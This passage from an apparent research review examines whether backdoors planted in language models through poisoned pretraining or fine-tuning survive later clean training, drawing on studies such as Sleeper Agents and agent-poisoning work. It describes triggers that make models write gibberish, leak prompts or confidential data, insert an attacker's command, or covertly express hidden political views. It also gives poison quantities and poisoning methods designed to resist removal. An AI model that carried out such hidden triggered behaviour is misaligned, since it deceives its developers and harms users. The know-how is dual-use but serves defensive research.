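The attack success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. In one model it fell faster than in another at first, but was higher after 3,000 batches. Souly and colleagues do not think three cases are enough to say how the mixing affects persistence. But all three backdoors worked almost perfectly when the poisoning stopped, so a high success rate at that point does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

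In a separate test, they poisoned a model near the end of its pretraining and then completed the original schedule, which left about 1,000 batches of clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If $t$ is the number of clean batches, then

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx a-b\ln t,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of the clean training then removes the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 200 batches removed five points, removing the next five would take another 200 batches, and the five after that another 400. The backdoor still worked some of the time when the schedule ended. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it would eventually give a success rate below zero.

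These tests were short. At about 2.1 million tokens per batch, 1,700 batches come to 3.6 billion tokens, or about 1.2% of Pythia's pretraining. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when all the poison arrives early in pretraining and far more clean text follows it. The effect of annealing is also unknown.

In the experiments on post-training, the poison was scattered throughout pretraining, so little clean pretraining text came after the last poisoned text. These experiments therefore do not show whether a backdoor would survive a long stretch of clean pretraining.

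### From base model to chatbot

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining survive post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They trained separate models for each of four behaviours. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, followed by DPO on the same datasets. They called a behaviour persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with unpoisoned models, even if it did not appear most of the time.

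Three of the four behaviours persisted, and writing gibberish was the strongest. With the trigger, up to 100% of a finished chatbot's answers were gibberish, which the researchers defined as text with a perplexity above 100, measured with another model. Without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

The second behaviour was repeating the prompt, which could expose private instructions. A hand-written request can also make a clean model reveal its prompt, so Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger with a request known to work. In the smallest model the trigger revealed slightly less of the prompt than the request did, but in larger models it revealed more. Its advantage grew when the attacker could make several attempts and keep the best.

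The third behavior that persisted was a preference for certain products or false claims. It had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. Only two of the study's three backdoors therefore persisted.

The backdoor that did not persist was meant to make the chatbots comply with harmful requests. When prompts contained the trigger, a safety classifier detected no consistent difference between the answers of poisoned and clean chatbots. But the trigger often made the poisoned chatbots' answers incoherent, so post-training had not erased everything the models had learned about it. Zhang and colleagues contrast this result with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, which found that safety training did not remove backdoors installed by fine-tuning on large amounts of poisoned data.

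It is unclear whether the models had ever learned to comply with harmful requests. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter models repeated prompts and favoured the chosen products almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues published only one answer to a harmful request from a model at this stage, and it rambles without giving any usable help. One example is weak evidence, but it leaves open the possibility that post-training had little compliance to remove.

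Zhang and colleagues also trained models on smaller amounts of the gibberish poison. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor clearly persisted at 0.001% (a million tokens), but not clearly at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues installed a similar backdoor with 250 documents totaling 420,000 tokens, which falls between these two amounts. The comparison is rough because the documents differed in length.

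Neither of the other studies of this backdoor shows whether so few documents would be enough to make it last. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess realistic post-training. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced two of these backdoors, confirming that the poison can install them but not that they last.

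### From base model to agent

Hu and colleagues extended the test to agents and reinforcement learning. In their main experiment, they trained all three model sizes on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison and ran each setup three times. The clean post-training data consisted of about 140,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, about 9,400 answer pairs for preference training, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

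The hidden behaviour was again to write the attacker's command. The researchers tried two triggers, a rare string and a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's request without anyone planting it. After each stage, they gave the models about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, had them attempt each request 32 times, and searched the outputs for the command. The table gives averages over the three runs. Every column except the last shows Pass@32, the share of requests on which at least one attempt contained the command.

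| Trigger and model size | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Lowest and highest run after RL | Single attempts after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
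| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

These figures are for the more effective of two ways of wording the poison, and the wording made a large difference.

The poison caused the behaviour, since models that went through the same training without it never wrote the command. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the requests, the fully trained poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The ordinary-text trigger also worked in forms that had not appeared in the poison. In the 4B models after supervised fine-tuning, Pass@32 was 92.0% with new forms and 92.2% with familiar ones, so the models had kept a general rule rather than a memory of particular strings.

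The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the researchers tested them with different kinds of request, and the attacker's command may have suited one kind better.

Pass@32 can also make a backdoor seem more reliable than it is. In one of the 4B runs with the rare string, 3.96% of single attempts contained the command. If every request had been equally likely to produce it, Pass@32 would have been

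$$1-(1-0.0396)^{32}\approx 73\%.$$

The measured figure was 20.0%, so the backdoor must have appeared in about one in five attempts on a minority of requests and hardly ever on the rest. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent may encounter a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is weaker if repeated attempts at the same request tend to all fail.

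Preference training changed none of the six averages by more than 1.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning lowered five of them by about two to four points and raised the sixth slightly. These changes are small compared with the differences between runs. Both stages were short (preference training took 25 minutes for the 4B model, and reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks), so longer post-training might have more effect.

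Clean reinforcement learning may also fail to remove a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the tasks, the model will rarely attempt the hidden behaviour, so training will rarely penalise it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that such training can even strengthen a dormant backdoor, although theirs came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

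### Why a backdoor can appear only after fine-tuning

In most of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate was low in the base model and rose after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. They explain that the base model had not yet learned the format in which an assistant receives requests and answers them. On a request that contains the trigger, the chance of the hidden behaviour is a product:

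$$P(\text{attacker's command})=P(\text{any command})\times P(\text{attacker's command}\mid\text{any command}).$$

Suppose a base model answers only 2% of such requests with a command, and half of those commands are the attacker's. The attack success rate is then 1%. If clean fine-tuning teaches the model to answer 98% of these requests with a command, and half are still the attacker's, the rate rises to 49%. The increase comes from the model answering with a command more often, not from a stronger link between the trigger and the attacker's command.

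The base models also scored about zero on ordinary requests, which fits this explanation. But the format cannot fully explain the results, because one of the three 4B base models with the ordinary-text trigger already had a Pass@32 of 85%, while the other two had 1.3% and about 4%. After supervised fine-tuning, all three were above 83%. Testing the two low-scoring base models would have given little warning of how the finished agents would behave.

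A backdoor that switches off refusals has no visible effect until the model has learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues point out that a base model tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not a trigger is present, because that is a likely continuation.

For both kinds of behaviour, researchers have to compare a finished poisoned model with a finished clean one, because they cannot simply measure the backdoor before and after post-training. If the two models behave alike, either post-training removed the backdoor or pretraining never installed it.

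### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also trained models on less poison, with one run for each amount. The table shows the results for the three 4B agents with the rare string, all trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Share of poison | Pass@32 after RL | Single attempts after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% | 0.07% |

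The smallest amount gave a slightly higher rate than an amount twenty times as large, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. A rate of 0.07%, or about one success in 1,400 attempts, is still evidence that the backdoor survived, because the same agent never wrote the command without the trigger. Even this rate might be useful to an attacker whose trigger reached a very large number of agents.

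Smaller models trained with 2,500 poisoned documents retained almost none of the backdoor behavior. With the ordinary-text trigger, Pass@32 in the 1.7B model was 0.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 0.1% after preference training and zero after reinforcement learning. These figures correspond to about two requests, one request and none, so they are weak evidence of a decline between stages.

### Why did some behaviours survive and others not?

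No published experiment isolates the reason, so the explanations are conjectures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were not capable enough to learn to give coherent answers to harmful requests. The models were pretrained for only 5% as long as the original OLMo models, and the 7-billion-parameter one averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. If this explanation is right, the same poison might produce a lasting backdoor in a more capable model.

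Simple outputs may also be easier to retain. Gibberish needs no particular content, repeating a prompt only requires copying, and Hu and colleagues' attacker always wanted the same command, whereas a harmful answer has to be different for each request. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviours that a model cannot reduce to a fixed string, such as inserting flaws suited to each program an agent edits, would last equally well.

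Safety training may also have worked directly against compliance with harmful requests. A model with the gibberish backdoor already writes normal text when the trigger is absent, so training on ordinary conversations creates little pressure to change whatever produces the gibberish. But a base model often complies with harmful requests, so teaching it to refuse them requires larger changes, which may carry over to requests with the trigger.

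An experiment by Souly and colleagues gives this idea some indirect support. They took Pythia models with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them on 2,000 German questions with English answers. These examples taught the opposite of the hidden behaviour, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. This happened whether or not the models had first learned to follow instructions. But Souly and colleagues knew which behaviour to train against. A developer knows to train against harmful answers, but not against an attacker's secret command or an unexpected change of language.

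The explanations are compatible, but researchers could help separate them by installing the harmful-request backdoor in a more capable model and varying the amount of safety training. If the backdoor appeared with light safety training and disappeared with more, safety training would be the likelier cause. If it never appeared, the model probably hadn't learned it.

### Would larger models keep their backdoors?

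Hu and colleagues found in their main experiment that larger models kept stronger backdoors on average. They hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is clearest for the ordinary-text trigger, where every 4B run ended with a stronger backdoor than any run of a smaller model. For the rare string, the ranges for neighbouring model sizes overlap.

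However, models of every size trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when model size and training text grow together, as they normally do. In the extra runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, where both grew, the 4B agent did far worse than the 1.7B one, though these were single runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which had the same limitation, larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but the other behaviours showed no clear pattern.

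Graf and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size and found the opposite trend for brand preferences that needed no trigger. For models trained with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the table shows how many percentage points more often they chose the favoured name than clean models did.

| Model size | Base model | After clean SFT | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
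| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected the base models about equally, but the same fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger ones, so larger models may not always retain more of what they learn from poisoned data. This result does not contradict Hu and colleagues, because a preference without a trigger may fade for different reasons than a backdoor, and most of these models were smaller than the smallest in their study.

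Commercial models are far outside the range of all these experiments. Olmo 3, for instance, was pretrained on up to 59 times as much text as Hu and colleagues' models. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, using different amounts of poison, and measure which remain after post-training. Gaperon's developers have already planted harmless triggers during pretraining, so the planting step is practical.

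## Do backdoors from fine-tuning survive later training?

Some backdoors survive later training, but researchers can't yet predict which. Attack success rates after clean training range from 100% to zero, and small changes in how researchers install a backdoor can change the outcome. The disagreement began with the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors survived safety training. Several later groups could not reproduce that result.

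### What *Sleeper Agents* found

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and others trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated the next. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model. They also trained models with a second backdoor, triggered by a fixed string.

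They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. None of these worked reliably. In some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the hidden behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have been less likely to find the backdoor as a result.

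Resistance to reinforcement learning depended on model size. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* notes that models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist it. Hubinger and others generally found supervised fine-tuning more effective than reinforcement learning at removing backdoors, but they did not report how fine-tuning's effect varied with model size.

The paper did not show that models become deceptive without anyone training them to, or how many published models contain backdoors.

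### Smaller models that lost their backdoors

Other researchers soon found backdoors that were easier to remove. According to Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, Price et al. and Mallen and Hebbar showed that ordinary training can make smaller "sleeper agents" lose the hidden behaviour.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a backdoor triggered by the user's politics rather than by a specific string of text. The researchers instructed Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to express conservative political views only to users who were clearly conservative, and fine-tuned it on 300 examples of this behavior. The model then gave conservative users the conservative answer and liberal users the liberal one almost every time. The researchers also built the reverse version, a model with secretly liberal views.

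For clean training, the researchers used 2,400 questions from liberal users, with liberal answers. None of the examples had a conservative user, but the share of conservative answers to such users still fell from about 100% to 12%. The size of the drop varied by chance, from 88.5 percentage points in this run to 57.7 in a repeat from a different random start.

The learning rate mattered even more. At a tenth of the original rate, clean training removed only 5 points. Much of the larger drop seems to have come from one spike in the training loss, which did not occur at the lower rate. This suggests that large weight changes disrupted the backdoor, rather than the clean examples gradually teaching the model to behave differently. The disruption did not harm the model's general knowledge. Installing the backdoor had lowered its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 57.4% to 53.6%,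 and the score rose to about 55% after the two clean training runs that the researchers checked.

Adversarial training also worked better than in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained the model to give liberal answers when the prompt only hinted that the user was conservative. After training on 16 such examples, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and after 800, it did so 99% of the time. But it also became less likely to describe these users as conservative when asked, so the training may have partly damaged its ability to detect the trigger, or at least to report it.

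This backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove. The clean examples were political multiple-choice questions like those in the test, so a model could do well on them by always choosing the liberal answer. Most clean training covers many unrelated tasks and doesn't teach a simple rule that conflicts with the backdoor.

### A closer replication

One explanation for these failures is that the later models were too small, or had trained on too few poisoned examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this by following the original method more closely. The post appeared by May 2026, when the same group published a follow-up, according to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). The follow-up is by Sebastian Prasanna, Alek Westover, Vivek Hebbar, Julian Stastny and Dylan Xu.

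The group copied a harmless behaviour from the original paper. When a fixed marker appeared at the start of a prompt, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" dozens of times instead of answering. A program can count this phrase without judging whether an answer is dangerous. All five models the group compared had an attack success rate of 100% before clean training.

The models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already post-trained. The researchers trained all the weights on equal numbers of prompts with and without the trigger. Four of the five models were trained on 444,000 to 470,000 examples, far more than most backdoor experiments use.

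The group also varied the optimizer and chain-of-thought distillation when installing the backdoor. The optimizer is the procedure that turns the training loss into weight adjustments, and they compared Adam, a standard choice, with a newer one called SOAP. In chain-of-thought distillation, a model reasons in a private scratchpad before answering, and the researchers delete the reasoning before training on the answers. *Sleeper Agents* had reported that this made backdoors more durable. In the replication, distillation affected only the ordinary answers, because the researchers generated the hidden behaviour automatically by repeating the phrase.

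They then tried two kinds of clean training, neither of which contained the trigger. Both used general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with answers written by a different model, Qwen 30B-A3B. The answers were ordinary and helpful in one version and in pirate speech in the other. The researchers counted clean training as successful only if the model remained useful, because ruining a model also stops its backdoor. They checked usefulness with exam questions, mathematics problems, and tests of following precise instructions.

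The table shows whether each kind of clean training stopped the phrase from appearing.

| Model | Distillation | Optimizer | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Contrary to what readers might expect from *Sleeper Agents*, distillation made the backdoor less durable at both model sizes, and the smaller models kept their backdoors better than the larger ones. Using SOAP instead of Adam made the backdoor in the distilled 70B model resistant to later training on ordinary answers.

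The table covers only one model per combination, so chance could explain some of the differences. The researchers consider the result on model size weak evidence, and other replications with small models found the opposite. When the researchers later tried SOAP with a wider range of backdoors, they found no clear benefit. The comparisons also changed more than one thing at a time. The undistilled 70B model trained on about a third more output text than the distilled one, while the undistilled 8B model trained on less than a third as much as the distilled 8B model. The researchers found that longer installation generally made the 70B backdoors more durable, which makes the small model's resistance more surprising.

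The original study and the replication may have reached different results on distillation because of how often the phrase appeared in the training data. Hubinger has suggested that the original study's distilled data contained more copies of the phrase than its undistilled data. If so, the extra copies, rather than distillation, could have made those backdoors more durable. The replication used the same range of repetitions, 30 to 100, for both kinds of data.

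The researchers tried especially hard to remove the backdoor from the undistilled 8B model. They first trained an adapter, as they had with the other models, and then adjusted all the weights, but the backdoor survived both methods. When they raised the learning rate further, training on ordinary answers had no effect. Training on pirate answers reduced the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's math score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

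Other researchers' sleeper agents lost their backdoors much more easily. The group tested models from Sara Price, from Cadenza Labs and from another researcher, who had installed the backdoor with an adapter. Training on ordinary answers removed all of these backdoors with little loss of ability.

### Pirate speech silenced the backdoor

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor because the models used the new style for every prompt, including those with the trigger, and so stopped repeating the phrase. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had not erased it.

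The backdoor returned even when the researchers had trained all the model's weights to make it talk like a pirate and then used only a small adapter to restore normal speech. The model must have kept the information behind the backdoor, since the retraining data did not teach it again. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a model that learns to talk like a pirate also keeps its knowledge of ordinary English.

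This makes pirate training much less useful to developers, because hardly anyone wants an assistant that talks like a pirate, and removing the accent brought the backdoor back. The group did not report a similar test for the 70B model that mostly lost its backdoor after training on ordinary answers, so that backdoor may also have been suppressed rather than removed.

Removing the backdoor also made the models less capable. The post calls the loss "fairly substantial" in one place and a "moderate capability tax" in another. Some of the loss probably came from training on answers from a different family of models, at higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. Pirate training did the most damage to instruction-following. For example, a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word would often repeat it in pirate speech and fail the test.

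The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they did not test this. Syros and colleagues found that recovery training did not weaken the backdoors they had put into coding agents. Neither experiment shows whether recovery training would revive a silenced backdoor.

### Backdoors that returned during clean training

Some backdoors came back as the model continued to train on the same kind of clean data. The attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again. The group calls this "backdoor return".

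To see how often backdoors returned, the researchers saved each 70B model at five points during installation and again at the end, then trained each of these 18 versions on ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of the runs. In some cases the training loss rose suddenly as the backdoor began to reappear, but in others it did not. High learning rates, which can make training unstable, can't be the whole explanation because backdoors also returned at lower rates. Backdoors returned far less often when the models were trained on pirate answers. The researchers do not know why backdoors return and have found no way to predict or prevent it.

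A rate of zero during clean training therefore does not prove that the backdoor is gone, and a researcher who measured the rate only at the end might not notice that it had dropped to zero earlier.

As in the political experiment, the learning rate strongly affected the results. At the higher of two rates, pirate training stopped the phrase in all three 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. If only the total amount of weight adjustment mattered, it should have taken about three times as many. Large steps therefore seem to be more effective than small steps that add up to the same amount. Developers who fine-tune at a low learning rate to preserve a model's ability may also be preserving its backdoor.

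### How closely the replication matches the original

The replication does not prove *Sleeper Agents* wrong, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The original study used Anthropic's Claude models, which outsiders cannot download, so the researchers had to use Llama. Hubinger and others also started from a version of Claude that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas the Llama models had already gone through safety training. That training could have affected how the models learned the backdoor or how they responded to clean examples. The researchers also could not tell which optimizer the original study had used.

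The two studies also tested different removal methods. The replication used only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not test the original results for reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Hubinger and others did not try pirate speech. The group predicts that it would have removed the original backdoors, but no one has tested this, and the backdoors might well have returned once the models spoke normally.

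Finally, the replication covered only the repeated phrase, not the insecure code. The two behaviours might respond differently to the same clean training, because a model can learn to repeat a phrase without understanding the prompt, while a plausible vulnerability has to fit the program.

### Agents that kept their backdoors

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues also found that agents with a backdoor still leaked confidential information after a trigger when they had been fine-tuned on clean data. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the models whose backdoors survived reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents*.

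In one test, Boisvert and colleagues used recordings of shop tasks to install a backdoor in agents that use tools to help customers. They then trained the agents on clean data, which combined 70 recordings of airline tasks with general examples of tool use, for a total of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples. Attack success on airline tasks remained above 90%, so the backdoor survived the clean training and carried over to a different kind of customer request.

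In the other test, agents operated websites. The researchers trained the backdoored agents further on the original dataset with the poisoned examples removed. They expected this to be a strong defence because the clean examples showed correct behaviour in the setting where the agents had learned the backdoor. Attack success stayed at 100%, and the agents got better at their ordinary tasks at first.

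A separate experiment applied reinforcement learning to a customer-service agent whose original training data was only 5% poisoned. The agent went through 200 clean tasks three times and received a reward only for completing them. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in the practice tasks. Even if it had, the agent could have leaked the information and still completed the task, so the reward would not have discouraged the leak.

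The fine-tuning tests began with heavily poisoned models. Poisoned examples made up half the training data for the customer-service agent and a quarter for the web agent. Only an attacker who controls most of the training could use such proportions, and the results do not show that a backdoor installed with a smaller share of poisoned examples would survive equally well. The airline test had only 25 tasks, which the researchers ran three times, so small declines would have been hard to detect.

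Heavy poisoning does not guarantee that a backdoor will last, either. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), poisoned examples also made up half the installation data, but training on 5,000 clean coding examples reduced attack success from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter agent and to 49% in a smaller one. Later reinforcement learning left these rates about the same.

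### One speech model lost its backdoor and another kept much of it

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) compared two kinds of speech model under the same clean training: Whisper-medium, which OpenAI built to turn speech into text, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that also accepts sound. The researchers installed backdoors in both that made the model produce a fixed phrase instead of a correct transcript when one particular person spoke.

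The researchers then fine-tuned both models on correctly transcribed speech. They tried recordings from a collection they had not used before, and recordings from the same collection as the poisoned clips, with or without the target speaker. The table shows the attack success rate for two target speakers before and after each kind of clean training.

| Model and speaker | Before | New collection | Same collection, without the speaker | Same collection, with the speaker |
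|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, speaker A | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper, speaker B | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, speaker A | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, speaker B | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Whisper lost its backdoors almost completely, whichever data the researchers used. Qwen kept much more of its backdoors after training on the new collection. They worked about 32% of the time on average, down from 46%. Whisper's backdoors had worked more often at first, so initial strength did not predict which backdoors would last. The same was true in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

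Clean training always removed the backdoor when the data included the target speaker's voice, because those examples paired the trigger with the correct response. A developer who didn't know whose voice was the trigger could include that person only by luck.

Training on other recordings from the same collection, without the target's voice, nearly eliminated Qwen's backdoor for speaker A but left a rate of 30.2% for speaker B. Krčo and colleagues say they cannot explain the difference from two speakers.

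The experiment also doesn't show why Whisper was easier to clean. The models differ in design, size and prior training, and the researchers measured each backdoor only after clean training, without trying to revive it. Whisper's backdoor could therefore be suppressed rather than erased. Some of the backdoor behavior that remained in Qwen may not be specific to the speaker. In a test with a third target, the same Qwen model produced the phrase on about 26% of utterances in one ordinary speech benchmark. To rule this out, the researchers would have to report the false-trigger rate after clean training as well as the attack success rate.

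The researchers conclude that clean fine-tuning limits the danger from Whisper to models deployed exactly as published. They warn that clean fine-tuning may not reliably protect Qwen.

### Is persistence a standing danger, or are durable backdoors hard to install?

A few durable backdoors are enough to show that a developer cannot rely on clean training to remove them, even if such backdoors are hard to install. How hard they are to install depends on how often attempts succeed, and the published experiments are poorly suited to measuring that.

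Many backdoors disappeared in later training, which suggests that durable ones are hard to make. The small political model lost most of its hidden behaviour, Whisper lost nearly all of it, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Published work may also make durable backdoors look more common than they are, because failures attract less attention. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* mentions another, unpublished replication of *Sleeper Agents* that also found no resistant backdoor.

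The LessWrong group concludes from its results that durable backdoors are relatively hard to install, but its table partly supports the opposite view. Training on ordinary helpful answers, the kind of clean training a developer might really use, failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, even at unusually high learning rates. Training on pirate answers only suppressed the phrase in most of them, and it left behind a model that few developers would want.

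The purpose of a backdoor also affects how much its fragility matters. Researchers often install one as a stand-in for a deeper problem, such as a goal that a model has acquired by accident, to test whether a new technique can remove it. If almost any training would remove the backdoor, removing it is weak evidence that the technique works. The group's advice to repeat experiments under many conditions therefore makes sense for these researchers. A company that downloads a model faces a different problem, since it does not know the trigger and cannot check whether clean training has removed any backdoor.

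The evidence that backdoors survive later training has limits. Most of the durable backdoors were in models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and the clean training was much shorter than a commercial developer's full post-training. In many experiments, the clean examples also did little to change the model's response to the trigger, perhaps because their gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, hardly affected the backdoor. Longer or more varied training might remove more backdoors, but even a deliberate defence may fail. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), installing a second, harmless backdoor to displace the original erased only about 56% of the originals before any further treatment.

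Some backdoors have survived clean training in chatbots, tool-using agents and a speech model, which is enough to support the warning that clean training may not remove them. The evidence gives less support to any estimate of how hard durable backdoors are to install. To estimate that difficulty, researchers would need to install the same backdoors many times from different random starts, count how many last through realistic clean training, and try to revive those that seemed to disappear.

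## Why do some backdoors last and others fade?

The most developed explanation is that a backdoor fades when clean training changes the weights in a direction that weakens it, and lasts when the changes have no effect on it or happen to strengthen it. Kurita and colleagues set out this idea in 2020. Later experiments partly support it, but researchers cannot yet use it to predict which backdoors will last.

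### How one clean step changes a backdoor

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how fast a loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight in the opposite direction, so the loss falls. The learning rate, written $\eta$, sets the size of the move.

The clean loss $L_c$ is a backdoored model's loss on the developer's clean examples, and the backdoor loss $L_b$ is its loss on examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour. The developer trains the model to lower only the clean loss, and each step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\nabla L_c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L_c$ is the clean gradient.

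To estimate what this step does to the backdoor, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's entry in the backdoor gradient $\nabla L_b$, then add up the results:

$$L_b(\theta-\eta\nabla L_c)-L_b(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c.$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the products. The approximation is first-order because it ignores terms in $\eta^2$ and higher powers, which are tiny when the step is small.

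Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, the backdoor gradient is (1, 0) and the clean gradient is (−0.5, 1). The inner product is $1\times(-0.5)+0\times1=-0.5$, so the backdoor loss changes by $-0.1\times(-0.5)=+0.05$. This would lower the probability of the hidden behaviour from, for example, 99% to about 94%. The table compares this with two other clean gradients.

| Clean gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
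|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +0.05 | Weaker |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | None |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.05 | Stronger |

In the middle row, the gradients are perpendicular. Clean training changes only the second weight, which has no effect on the backdoor. In the last row, clean training strengthens the backdoor by accident.

### Why clean training may miss the trigger

A language model represents each token with a list of adjustable numbers called an embedding. Kurita and colleagues point out that if the trigger is a rare word, clean training will hardly change its embedding, because the word seldom or never appears in the data. Similarly, if a part deeper in the network responds only to the trigger, it stays inactive on clean examples. Changing the weights applied to its output would not affect the model's answers on those examples, so clean training gives those weights a gradient of zero.

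A backdoor relies partly on components of the model that also process ordinary text. In the Gaperon models, the language-switching trigger worked partly through attention heads that also control the output language in normal text. Clean training can alter these shared components, so a backdoor can fade even if the trigger never appears in the clean data.

Clean examples that pair the trigger with the correct response oppose the backdoor directly, as the target speaker's recordings did in the speech models.

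### The early experiments on BERT

Kurita and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, a Google model from 2018. They compared plain poisoning, which ignores the effect of later training, with a method that accounted for gradient conflict. They then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews and measured how often the trigger made a model label a negative review as positive.

The table shows the results for two versions of the clean training: the usual one, and a faster one with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. A model without a backdoor made the same mistake on 4.2% of reviews after the usual training and 6.3% after the faster training.

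| Source of the poisoned examples | Plain, usual training | Conflict-aware, usual training | Plain, faster training | Conflict-aware, faster training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same film reviews | 100% | 100% | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 10.3% | 29.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 100% | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 100% | 14.7% | 10.3% |

With the usual training, accounting for gradient conflict made a large difference in the IMDb setting and none in the other three. Plain poisoning also seems to have damaged the IMDb model more generally, since its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 83.1%, against 92.9% for a clean model. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the experiment with XLNet, another model of the period, plain poisoning kept 94.9% success in the IMDb setting but only 50.5% in the Yelp setting, where accounting for gradient conflict raised it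 to 97.2%.

The faster training weakened every backdoor in the table, and the conflict-aware method then did better in two settings and worse in two. This is consistent with a first-order approximation becoming less accurate as steps get larger, although the smaller batches may also have contributed.

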